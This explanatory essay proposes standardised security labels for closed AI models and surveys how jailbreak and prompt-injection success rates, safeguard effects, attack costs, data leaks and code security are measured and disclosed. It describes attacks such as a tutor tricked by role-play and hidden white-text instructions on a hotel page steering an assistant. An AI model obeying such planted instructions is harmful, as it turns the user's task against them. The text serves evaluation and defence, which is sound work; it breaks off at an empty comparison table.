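# Security labels for AI models: what they could report and whether closed-model providers can publish them without opening the model

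## What is a security label for an AI model, and what problem would it solve?

A security label is a short summary of how an AI model performed in security tests. Every company that offers a model would use the same format, so buyers could compare models the way shoppers compare foods by their nutrition labels. No standard label exists yet. Several security firms and research groups publish their own scorecards, and the companies that train models publish long documents about them, but these don't use the same tests or layout.

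The typical reader of a label would be a firm choosing a model. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that reads claimants' emails and looks up their policies, and has narrowed the choice to two products from different providers (companies that train models and offer access to them). Both are closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can reach only through an API or similar means. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. In this case, the insurer's software sends the text of an email to the provider's computers and gets a draft reply back. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. A firm that builds on an open model, such as Meta's Llama 2, can keep the weights on its own machines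 and examine them. The insurer has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs but sees nothing in between.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are the two kinds of attack that matter here. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor instructed to give hints but never finished essays might write the essay if a pupil asks it to play a teacher reading a sample answer aloud. In a prompt injection, the attack is in material the model reads, and the user is innocent. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare hotels, one hotel's web page contains an instruction to AI models, in white text on a white background, to rank that hotel first, and the assistant obeys.

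Providers also run safeguards around the model, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing a card number. These can greatly change test results. VentureBeat cites a test in which LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards from Meta, cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved their goal) from 17.6% without it to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. A figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know whether the model was tested with its safeguards on.

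The insurer could ask both providers for an attack success rate and still be no wiser. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the networking and security company Cisco, tested 15 closed models in two ways: with 2,006 single prompts per model, and with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave way to 2.74% of the single prompts and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to about 34%. In the conversations the order reversed, with 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite. If each provider published only its better number, both would be telling the truth, and a buyer who set 2.74% beside 7.89% would be comparing two different tests. (Cisco ran the models without the content filters and instructions of a finished product, so these figures are no verdict on what an insurer would actually buy.)

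A buyer needs security results that come from a common method and name the systems tested. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about prompt injection and found that the four companies differed on every point it compared. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, used a single method to grade 39 AI systems for resistance to jailbreaks, but it removed the systems' names from the results.

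### Three things that "AI security" can mean

The phrase covers at least three properties, and a product can be good at one and bad at another.

The security of an AI model can mean three things. The first is resistance, or how well the model withstands jailbreaks, prompt injections and similar attacks. The second is how well the provider protects its systems and its customers' data. If a thief steals an administrator's password at the provider, a customer's emails may leak even though nobody fooled the model. The third is offensive capability, or how much the model could help somebody attack others. Governments often mean this when they talk about AI security. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a White House framework of August 2026 for testing how well advanced models can hack, which is different from how easily a hacker can manipulate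 them.

AI security and AI safety overlap. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, draws the usual distinction between AI security, which protects the system from threats, and AI safety, which keeps the system from causing harm. But it also acknowledges that prompt injection involves both, since an attack on the system can end with the model producing toxic content or exposing personal information. A resistance score therefore inevitably covers some of both.

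A security label is mainly about resistance. It can reasonably include a few lines on the provider's own protection, because buyers need to know about it and everyone agrees that more is better. If the label also includes offensive capability, it should report that on a separate, named line. A grade that averaged capability and resistance could be the same for a model that can write working attack code but refuses every attempt to obtain it and a weak model that obeys anyone but can't produce anything dangerous. Less capability is also not clearly better for the buyer, since a firm's security team may want a model that is good at finding holes in the firm's software.

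Even among measures of resistance, the choice of attack matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a ranking, launched by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, that estimates how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This kind of resistance is important to the public, but the insurer would learn little from the ranking about whether a sentence hidden in a claimant's email can take over its assistant.

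### From food labels to security labels

Security labels for AI models are patterned on the "Nutrition Facts" panel that the US Food and Drug Administration requires on packaged food. In AI, early versions of the idea applied to data. "Data set nutrition labels" is one of several names for documents that describe a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. They help developers decide what to train on.

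Twilio, which sells software for automating communication with customers, applied the idea to a commercial product. Axios' *Nutrition labels aim to boost trust in AI* (2023) covered the launch that August, when some businesses were discouraging staff from using AI features at all because of privacy and security worries. Twilio's "AI Nutrition Facts" show which model a feature uses, whether customer data is used for training, whether the customer can switch the feature off, and whether a human is in the loop. They also place each feature on a four-step "privacy ladder". Twilio explains that at level 1 a model uses a customer's data only for that customer and without personally identifiable information, while at level 4 personal data from several customers trains a shared model. Twilio also released a free online tool that other companies could use to make similar labels.

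One filled-in label, Twilio's *Generative Audiences Nutrition Facts Label*, describes a feature that builds lists of customers from written instructions. It gives the privacy level as 1, marks the feature as optional, and names the base model as Claude Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model reached through Amazon's cloud. A buyer can quickly see whose model the feature uses, but these fields don't cover security in the sense of resistance to attack, such as whether a malicious instruction could misdirect the feature.

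The US government took up the idea in March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published a report on AI accountability. Its chapter on disclosure reproduced Twilio's label as an illustration. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) defined AI nutritional labels as presenting the most important information about a model in a "relatively brief, standardized, and comparable form". NTIA argued for them because existing documentation was uneven. Meta's documentation for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection, but for LLaMA 2 the company mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. NTIA complained that readers cannot compare such documents and, worse, cannot tell whether a figure is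 missing because the company is hiding something or because it never looked. The agency also wanted disclosures at several levels of detail to serve both the public and researchers. It left the contents of a label to later standards, and the gaps it discussed concerned training data and system design more than resistance to attack.

Versions about security followed, including RiskRubric and an "AI Nutrition Label" from the security vendor Securin, both of which have outsiders grade the models. RiskRubric is a one-page report card with grades from A to F. Sima (2025) offered it in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* as an answer to security leaders who ask, "Can I trust this model for my data and my customers?"

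Some proposals would have providers publish the summary themselves, but most don't quite describe a security label for closed models. Sidhpurwala and colleagues asked for a minimum set of fields in every model's documentation and a common specification for safety evaluations, but they were writing about models that anyone can download. In *AI Model Facts*, an essay from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault proposes that developers of base models publish a brief fact sheet listing items such as the release date, the languages supported and scores on well-established benchmarks. He cites Twilio's label as an alternative, and his own fact sheet has no line for security.

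Conley and Chang come much closer, describing the content of a label for closed models but not the one-page format. They want results from single prompts and from conversations side by side, a breakdown by type of attack with every model release, and a plain warning wherever a figure rests on few trials. They suggest that buyers' procurement rules could require vendors to disclose the paired figures. They also argue that providers should document how settings alter the results. In xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, the success rate of conversational attacks was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. Cisco has a commercial interest here, since it sells AI security products and runs its own leaderboard. The argument for paired figures doesn't depend on that interest, because anyone with API access and a budget can repeat the comparison.

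### Why quality that buyers cannot see goes unrewarded

Conley and Chang call the gap between published scores and measured behaviour an "information asymmetry", a term from economics. The standard account of what such a gap does to a market is George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*. Akerlof looked at used cars, where only the seller knows whether the car is a lemon (a bad one). Help Net Security's *Software security in a market for lemons* applies his account to software.

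Suppose that half the providers in a market defend their models well and half badly, and that a buyer would pay 100 for a well-defended model and 60 for a poorly defended one. The buyer cannot tell which is which, so offers the average, 80. A well-defended model costs 90 to supply, so its provider loses 10 on each sale and either cuts the defences or leaves the market. The share of poorly defended models then rises, and as buyers notice, their offers fall towards 60. Eventually only poorly defended models are on sale, even though buyers would have paid 100 for a well-defended one that cost 90 to supply.

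Anderson and Moore, writing on the economics of information security, reach the same conclusion about software. They argue that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers get no compensation for strengthening their code. A label would stop the process at its first step by letting the buyer offer 100 to one provider and 60 to the other.

In real AI markets, firms buy a model mainly for its capabilities and price, and security is only one of many other attributes. The theory therefore predicts that providers will spend too little on security, not that good models will disappear. Some providers evidently spend on it anyway. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak tried, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to numerous universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.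 The providers of the two resistant models had no standard label to reward them, so they must have had other reasons to invest in security. Still, the differences among the four models are what one would expect if ordinary buyers put little financial pressure on providers with weaker security.

An older objection to the whole analogy is that sellers of security, unlike Akerlof's car seller, are as ignorant as their customers. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) made this objection in reply to Anderson, and the essay *The Market for Silver Bullets* discusses the situation at length. The 2010 post cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This is evidence of general ignorance more than of ignorant sellers, and the post acknowledges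 that the survey does not distinguish between the two positions.

The distinction still matters for labels, because a label only has to get providers to disclose how their models fare if they already know, and otherwise somebody has to measure it first. AI providers seem to know part of it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, so the company plainly tests. But a provider that had tested GPT-5.4 only with single prompts would have known about the 2.74% and not the 24.68%.

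A bad label could also do harm. Anderson and Moore note that some evaluation schemes were so badly managed that "approved" products were less secure than random ones. Buyers who trust such a label pay more for a less secure product.

### Sharing results without opening the model

A provider can publish security figures without releasing the model's weights, so a closed model can still have a label. How useful the label would be depends on whether anyone can measure the figures, whether anyone else can check them, and whether publishing them is safe.

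Measurement looks the easiest. Cisco tested 15 models through their APIs, and FAR.AI tested four using combinations drawn from more than 60 common jailbreaks. Neither needed the providers to release anything.

Checking is harder when the figure comes from the provider, because the buyer has to trust that the test took place as described and that the tested model is the one on sale. Cryptography and special hardware may help. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model, the UK AI Safety Institute supplied the test, and the non-profit OpenMined ran both inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. The model (GPT-2,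 from 2019) and the biology questions were both public stand-ins. The trial showed that the procedure works, but did not test it on a current model, which would be many times larger.

Whether a test result is safe to publish depends on how much detail it includes. A single percentage helps an attacker very little, but the wording of a successful jailbreak reveals the attack itself. FAR.AI published a redacted report after sharing the full version with the leading AI companies, and offered the full version on request to government bodies and established security researchers. Anthropic has proposed a similar rule for legislation, under which developers would publish summaries of their tests and results but could redact trade secrets or anything that would materially compromise the model's security, provided that they identify and justify each omission. According to Semafor's *The White House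 maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House does not plan to release the details of its own framework for testing hacking ability, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

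## What could the label report?

A label could report how often prompt injections and jailbreaks succeed, with and without safeguards, and how much a successful attack costs. It could also report how often the model leaks private data or its own instructions, how secure the code it writes is, and how the provider handles customers' data, reported flaws and incidents. Most of these items are attack success rates or calculated from similar counts.

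### How to calculate an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but testers disagree about what counts as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published rates count goals, not attacks. The tester tries to get the model to answer each harmful request on a list, then reports the share of requests it eventually answered. More tries per request therefore mean a higher rate.

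A study of Llama 2 reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The researchers generated 392 answers per request for the winning method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request for the rival. A request that has a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

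The 98% comes from a formula. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Repeated attempts matter to the insurer because an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

The formula serves as a warning and shouldn't replace a measurement, because it can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of a test's 200 scenarios and never in the other 199. The success rate is 0.5% after one attempt per scenario and still 0.5% after 100. Whenever some scenarios are easier than others, using the average rate in the formula overstates the effect of repetition. The formula can understate the danger when an attacker learns from each reply, because the fiftieth attempt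 is then more likely to succeed than the first.

Applying the formula to each request separately doesn't fix the problem either. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two models with 159 harmful requests and tried to predict the success rate over 1,000 attempts from only 100. The request-by-request formula missed the measured rate by 12 percentage points on average, and its errors were underestimates. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the formula sets that request's success probability to zero and therefore predicts that it will never succeed, however many more attempts are made.

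The paper's own method starts from a distribution of attack success probabilities across requests. The share of requests on which the attack has not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where the tester estimates α from the data. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts would cut that share from 40% to about 16%. The method brought the average error down to 1.7 points. It is a good way to save money on testing, but the estimate applies only to the attack, model and grader that produced the data. A label should preferably report measured rates, at one attempt and at a larger stated number of attempts.

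"Success over ten attempts" is also ambiguous. It usually means that at least one attempt succeeds, which is the relevant measure when one leaked file is enough to cause harm. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count that requires every attempt to succeed. Over ten attempts, an attack that works 90% of the time would score almost 100% on the usual count and about 35% on the strict one.

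### What a clean result proves

A label that reports a failure rate of zero also needs to report the number of trials. If a model's true failure rate were p, the chance that it would resist all 1,000 attacks in a test would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same answer. If attempts are independent, a rate of 0.3% would still give an attacker about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

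Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if each scenario counts as one trial. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to kinds of attack the tester didn't think of.

Rates above zero need a margin of error too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AI safety institute within Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better.

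### Prompt injection on each surface

A tester measures a model's vulnerability to prompt injection by giving it an ordinary task, hiding an instruction in the material the task requires, and checking whether the model follows that instruction. For the insurer, the test might use a claimant's email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward the policy file to an outside address.

The label needs a separate rate for each surface, meaning each setting in which the model encounters untrusted material, such as web pages, email, code or connected apps. Suppose a model follows 0.2% of the instructions hidden in web pages and 9.8% of those hidden in emails. A tester who runs equal numbers of both will report 5%, while one who runs nine web pages for every email will report about 1.2%. The insurer couldn't tell from either figure that email is the problem.

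The rate of successful prompt injections does not measure how much harm each one causes. Recommending the wrong hotel and forwarding a customer's file each count as one failure unless the tester separates them. A model can also have a low rate because it isn't useful. For example, an assistant that ignores every email will never follow malicious instructions in one. The label should therefore report the share of ordinary tasks the model completes alongside the injection rate.

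### Jailbreaks and the people or programs that grade them

For jailbreaks, the tester sends requests that the model should refuse, disguised in various ways, and a grader decides whether each reply gave real help. The grader is usually another language model, because human grading is slow and expensive. Either the requests or the grader can make the result inaccurate.

Some requests classed as harmful in tests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the whole set without a jailbreak. A label should therefore also give the rate at which the model answers the same requests without a jailbreak, so that buyers can see how much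 the jailbreak added.

The grader's mistakes can make equally resistant models look different. If a is the true success rate, the rate that the tester reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes that the grader catches) × a + (share of failures that it wrongly flags) × (1 − a)

If attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, a grader that is right on 80% of each model's replies can still produce different success rates for them. If it catches 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, the tester reports a success rate of 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the tester reports 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They recommend checking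 the grader separately on each model, because its overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem.

A jailbreak rate doesn't measure what the attacker gains, even when the responses are graded well. Rude jokes and working attack code both count as successes, though a buyer may care about only one of them.

### Results with and without safeguards

A filter can cut the attack success rate tenfold, as Meta's LlamaFirewall did in the test described earlier. The buyer needs the rate with safeguards on, since that is the product on sale. The rate with safeguards off shows how often attacks would succeed if an attacker got past the filter, or if the buyer reached the model through a route without one.

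The best-developed argument for publishing results both with and without safety measures concerns dangerous knowledge. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that a model may look safe only because it is not very capable, in which case its safety measures remain unproven for the next, stronger version. If a provider publishes only the results with safety measures in place, outsiders cannot judge how much damage the model could do if those measures fail.

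They illustrated this with four models of the time. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with under 15%. Either test alone would have missed the difference between a knowledgeable model that refuses and one that doesn't. (The researchers had no access to the models without their safety measures, so they used harmless-looking questions as a stand-in.)

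A security label with a "safeguards off" column should define "off". Bowen and colleagues mean a model before any safety measures, including its training to refuse. Buyers more often want to know about the model with that training but without the surrounding filters. The two versions can give very different numbers.

### What an attack costs

If one model yields to an attack on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts reports a 100% attack success rate for both. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose also counting the attacker's computation, following the old security practice of rating a lock or cipher by the work needed to break it.

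Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. One reply takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and L the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). A reply of 300 tokens from a model with 7 billion weights costs about 4.2 trillion. The tester adds up the operations for the target's replies, for any second model that writes the attacks, and for the grader. Plotting the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent so far gives a curve, and two summary figures come from it:

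- Compute to 50% risk is the average computation per target at which half the attacks have succeeded. If the attacks never get that far within the test, the figure is infinite.
- Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the total computation, or roughly how much success the attacker gets for each unit spent.

The measure distinguishes models that have similar attack success rates. When a second model rewrote the attacks after each refusal, they eventually succeeded on 99% of targets against the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 97% against the largest. Reaching 50% took 15.5 trillion operations against the smallest model and 38.9 trillion against the largest. The gap also depended on the type of attack. Attacks that search through the model's weights took 20 times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest, but ready-made jailbreak templates took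 only 2.8 times as much. Within a single model, the computation needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

The calculation needs the number of weights, which providers of closed models often keep secret. It also makes larger models look harder to break, partly because they use more computation per reply, although an attacker on a closed model pays the provider's listed price. Money is the more practical unit, and FAR.AI's ranking uses it. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, allowed at most ten attempts, and used no attacks tailored to a particular defence. Whatever the unit, a figure for the resources an attack needs leaves out the attacker's skill, and it can drop sharply as soon as somebody posts a working method online.

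### Leaks of private data and system instructions

A product built on a model usually starts every conversation with system instructions, which the buyer supplies and the user doesn't see. The insurer's might include rules for spotting fraud. A tester can check for leaks by planting an invented secret in these instructions, or in a customer's file that the current user has no right to read, and counting the attempts that extract it. This gives an ordinary attack success rate, and the tester knows exactly what to look for. But a program that searches replies for the exact secret will miss it if the model translates it, paraphrases it or spells it backwards.

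Leaks from training data need another test, such as a membership inference attack, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a minimal test of privacy, since an attacker who can't tell whether a record was there is unlikely to reconstruct it. One simple score is the attack's hit rate minus its false alarm rate. An attack that flags 60% of the records in the training data and 50% of similar records outside it scores 10 points, and guessing scores zero. The tester can only calculate this by knowing which records the provider used. For most closed models only the provider knows, so the score would have to come from the provider or from someone it gives that information to.

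### The security of the code the model writes

This risk exists even when nobody attacks the model. A programmer can ask the model for code and get code with a security flaw that somebody exploits months later. A firm that uses an AI model to write software will want this line on the label, but the insurer with its email assistant doesn't need it.

Damie and colleagues built a benchmark, TOSSS, from a public database of known software flaws. For each flaw, they took the faulty function and its corrected version. In one pair, the only difference is an added check that an address in memory isn't empty. They showed a model both versions in random order and asked it to pick one. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picked the secure version, so guessing gives 0.5.

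Fourteen open and closed models scored between 0.48 and 0.89 on 500 code pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. Kimi K2.5 got the highest score, on C and C++, with a prompt that asked for the more secure version. Without that hint, the best score was GLM-5's 0.878, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were within 0.02 of it. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 0.03 either way, so the order of the top models means little. At the bottom, Mistral Large 2512 did no better than chance.

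Choosing secure code is easier than writing it. Damie and colleagues defend their test by arguing that a model that can't recognise secure code is unlikely to write it. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The repairs are also public, so models may have seen some of them in training.

Results for writing secure code look worse. For its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode had models fill a gap in each of 80 functions, across four languages, and scanned the results for four kinds of flaw. On average, 56% of the results were secure, and the best model in the latest group, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode sells code-scanning tools and used its own scanner. The breakdown by flaw is more useful than the average. Models avoided flaws that let an attacker slip commands into a database query (SQL injection) in 83% of cases, but avoided flaws that let an attacker forge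 entries in a program's records (log injection) in only 12%.

A count of flaws also treats a small one and a disastrous one alike. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, tried to correct for this with a score called Model Exposure. They began with 17 Python tasks and made ten rewordings of each. Each model then wrote 25 programs per wording, and a scanner looked for the flaw in question. For each task they calculated

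Prompt Exposure = log₂ of the average, over all wordings, of 2^S × P × R

where S is the usual severity of that flaw on the industry's scale from 0 to 10, P is the share of programs that contained it, and R, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely people are to use that wording. A result below zero counts as zero. Suppose the severity is 8, half the programs have the flaw and R is 1. Then the score is log₂(256 × 0.5), or 7. Each further halving of the flaw's frequency takes off one more point. Model Exposure combines the 17 task scores in the same way (the log₂ of the average of 2 to the power of each score), which gives the worst ones extra weight.

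Weighting flaws by severity changed the ranking of the seven models. The largest CodeLlama wrote insecure code most often, in 32% of its valid programs, yet it had the best Model Exposure score, 3.9. A smaller CodeLlama wrote insecure code in 24% of its valid programs and had the worst score, 4.9. Many of the larger model's flaws were of the least severe type. Whether the larger model was safer depends on how far one trusts the severity scale, and Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that security practitioners often object to treating the scale this way. They tested only open models, but the formula needs only a model's output, so it would also work on closed models.

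The wording of requests mattered a great deal in their tests. One model wrote insecure code every time it was given one request for a web page that greets its visitor, and never when given a nearly identical request. A code score based on a single wording per task is therefore of little use.

### What the provider does

The buyer needs some facts that can't be learned by testing the model: how many days the provider keeps the insurer's emails, whether it trains on them, how long it takes to fix a reported flaw, and how soon it tells customers about a break-in. These are mostly durations and yes-or-no answers, so they fit easily on a label.

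Many of the items a label could report are promises, so the label should use a record where one exists. A median repair time of 12 days is better evidence than a policy of repairing flaws promptly, but it leaves out flaws the provider hasn't fixed yet, so the label should also give the number still open. Incident counts are harder to interpret, because a provider that looks for incidents and reports them honestly will seem worse than one that does neither. I would print the deadline for telling customers about an incident instead.

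### The fine print

Two labels can be compared only if the tests behind them match. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. For a security label, that comes down to seven details:

- the model's version and settings, such as whether reasoning mode was on
- the date, because a provider can change a model or its filters without changing the name
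- whether safeguards were on or off, and which ones
- the type of attacker, for example a fixed list of prompts or an attacker who adapts to the replies
- the number of targets and the number of attempts at each
- the grader, and how often people checked its verdicts
- who ran the test, and who paid for it

ISED advises evaluators to keep attack prompts and a large part of the test set private, because providers may otherwise train on the questions.

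*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for much of this. It is a one-page summary of a model's test results, designed to appear wherever people access the model, including the dashboards for closed models. Each row lists the test's purpose, the benchmark, the metric and the score, with separate columns for the simplest way of prompting and for any other. Developers can leave a cell empty, so readers can see what was not tested.

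EvalCards let developers choose their own benchmarks, which limits the work involved. I think this is the wrong choice for a security label, because a provider could report only the tests that its model passes. Every provider would have to report at least a few of the same tests. Dhar and colleagues have also not yet tried the cards on users, so we don't know whether buyers would understand them.

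### One grade or several figures?

A single letter grade is quick to read, and a busy buyer may read nothing else, but somebody has to decide how much each line of the label counts toward it. Suppose one product fails 1% of prompt-injection tests and 9% of jailbreak tests, while another fails 9% and 1%. With equal weights, both average 5% and get the same grade. Because the insurer's assistant reads strangers' emails, the insurer should choose the product that better resists injections. A company that runs a public chatbot with no access to files should probably choose the other.

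When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for OLMo 2, an open model, they found one safety score, 80.6, averaged over six datasets. They couldn't tell from it how the model did on toxicity, bias or any other single risk. The CodeLlama case shows that even reasonable weights in an average can reverse the ranking.

The label should present the figures first. If buyers insist on a grade, it would be better to give a separate one for each use, such as "reading email", publish how much each result counts toward it, and cap the grade if any one result is very bad.

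### A specimen label

The label below, including its product, companies and figures, is fictional. Figures are percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets, and lower is better unless otherwise noted.

| INVENTED SPECIMEN: Sample Assistant 2.1 | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, web pages, 1 attempt | 8 (5–13) | 0.5 (0.1–3) |
| Prompt injection, web pages, within 100 attempts | 45 (38–52) | 11 (7–16) |
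| Prompt injection, email, 1 attempt | 12 (8–17) | 3 (1–6) |
| Prompt injection, email, within 100 attempts | 62 (55–68) | 29 (23–36) |
| Jailbreak, 1 attempt | 10 (7–15) | 2 (1–5) |
| Jailbreak, within 100 attempts | 54 (47–61) | 17 (12–23) |
| Attacker's spending per target until half the jailbreaks succeed (higher is better) | $2.10 | Not reached at $5 |
| System instructions leaked, within 100 attempts | 71 (64–77) | 38 (32–45) |
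| Another customer's planted record leaked, 1,000 single attempts | Not tested | 0 (at most 0.3) |
| Coding tasks completed securely, no hint (higher is better) | Not tested | 61 (54–68) |
| Ordinary tasks completed (higher is better) | 94 (90–97) | 90 (85–93) |

| INVENTED SPECIMEN: practices and fine print | |
|---|---|
| Customer data | Kept for 30 days; not used for training |
| Reported flaws | Median repair time 12 days; 3 open for more than 90 days |
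| Incidents | Customers told within 72 hours |
| Version and settings | Build of 14 August 2026, reasoning mode on |
| Dates of test | 1–5 September 2026 |
| Safeguards | Example AI's input and output filters; refusal training in place throughout |
| Attacker | Automated, adapts to replies, ordinary API access |
| Size of test | 200 targets or tasks per line unless stated |
| Grader | A language model; people checked 10% of its verdicts and overturned 2% of those |
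| Tester | Example Labs, an outside laboratory; Example AI paid |

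## What do providers publish now, and can buyers compare it?

Buyers can compare very little of what providers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI publish success rates for prompt injection, but mostly from tests they designed themselves. Google claims that its Gemini 3 models resist injections better than earlier ones but gives no rates. Meta's best-known figures describe a set of safeguards rather than a model. The closest thing to a shared measure is a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic and OpenAI both now cite it, but they give different figures on it for the same model.

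### What the published percentages count

VentureBeat's June 2026 comparison of the four companies used results on four surfaces from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. On one of them, the browser, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards and 0.5% after. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had only one figure, a robustness score of 0.963 for connectors, which link a model to a user's other apps. The score is the share of attacks that failed.

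The browser figures match Anthropic's own card, but VentureBeat's headline left out a second figure for each. The test used 129 web environments with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. The 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only injections the model encountered. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments, or 62.8%. With safeguards on, the same two measures were 0.5% and 3.9%.

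A buyer can't calculate one measure from the other, because the successes clustered in the easier environments. If all the environments had been equally hard, the attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of them. These results are for the model with "thinking" on, meaning it reasons at length before it acts. With thinking off, no attack got past the safeguards.

VentureBeat also wrote that the browser attacker adapted in real time, but the card contradicts this. Professional attackers developed the injections against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that the reused injections may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model, so an attacker who studied Opus 4.8 might do better than 31.5%. The attacker did adapt in the coding tests and in the computer-use tests, where the model operates a computer through its screen.

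OpenAI's disclosures have changed a good deal since GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the connectors test on the grounds that recent models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart, so there is no newer score to compare with the 0.963. The card instead reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections (those hidden in material the model reads) from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that, for 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

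Those two tests give different estimates of how much OpenAI has improved. The failure rate fell eighteenfold on OpenAI's own test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but about threefold on Gray Swan's. One possible reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra had already encountered that kind of attacker.

VentureBeat wrongly said that Meta had published no card for a closed model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines one, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Samadi praises the report for separating the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them, and the report includes confidence intervals and a log of changes. But his account focuses on chemical and biological misuse, which won't help the insurer judge whether an email can hijack its assistant. The Meta figures in VentureBeat's comparison are for LlamaFirewall, which a buyer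 could use with many different models.

Google reports on Gemini 3 Pro in a model card, a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework and a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks using several documents can work if readers get clear guidance on how to navigate them, but fails when the short card circulates alone. VentureBeat found no rate for prompt injection in either the card or the framework report. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's overview of its tests often listed tests without their results. He added that Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5 did the same in several places.

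The table covers only prompt injection. VentureBeat's two comparisons are the source for the Google and Meta columns and for the details of Anthropic's tool-use test and bounty.

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google: Gemini 3 | Meta: LlamaFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
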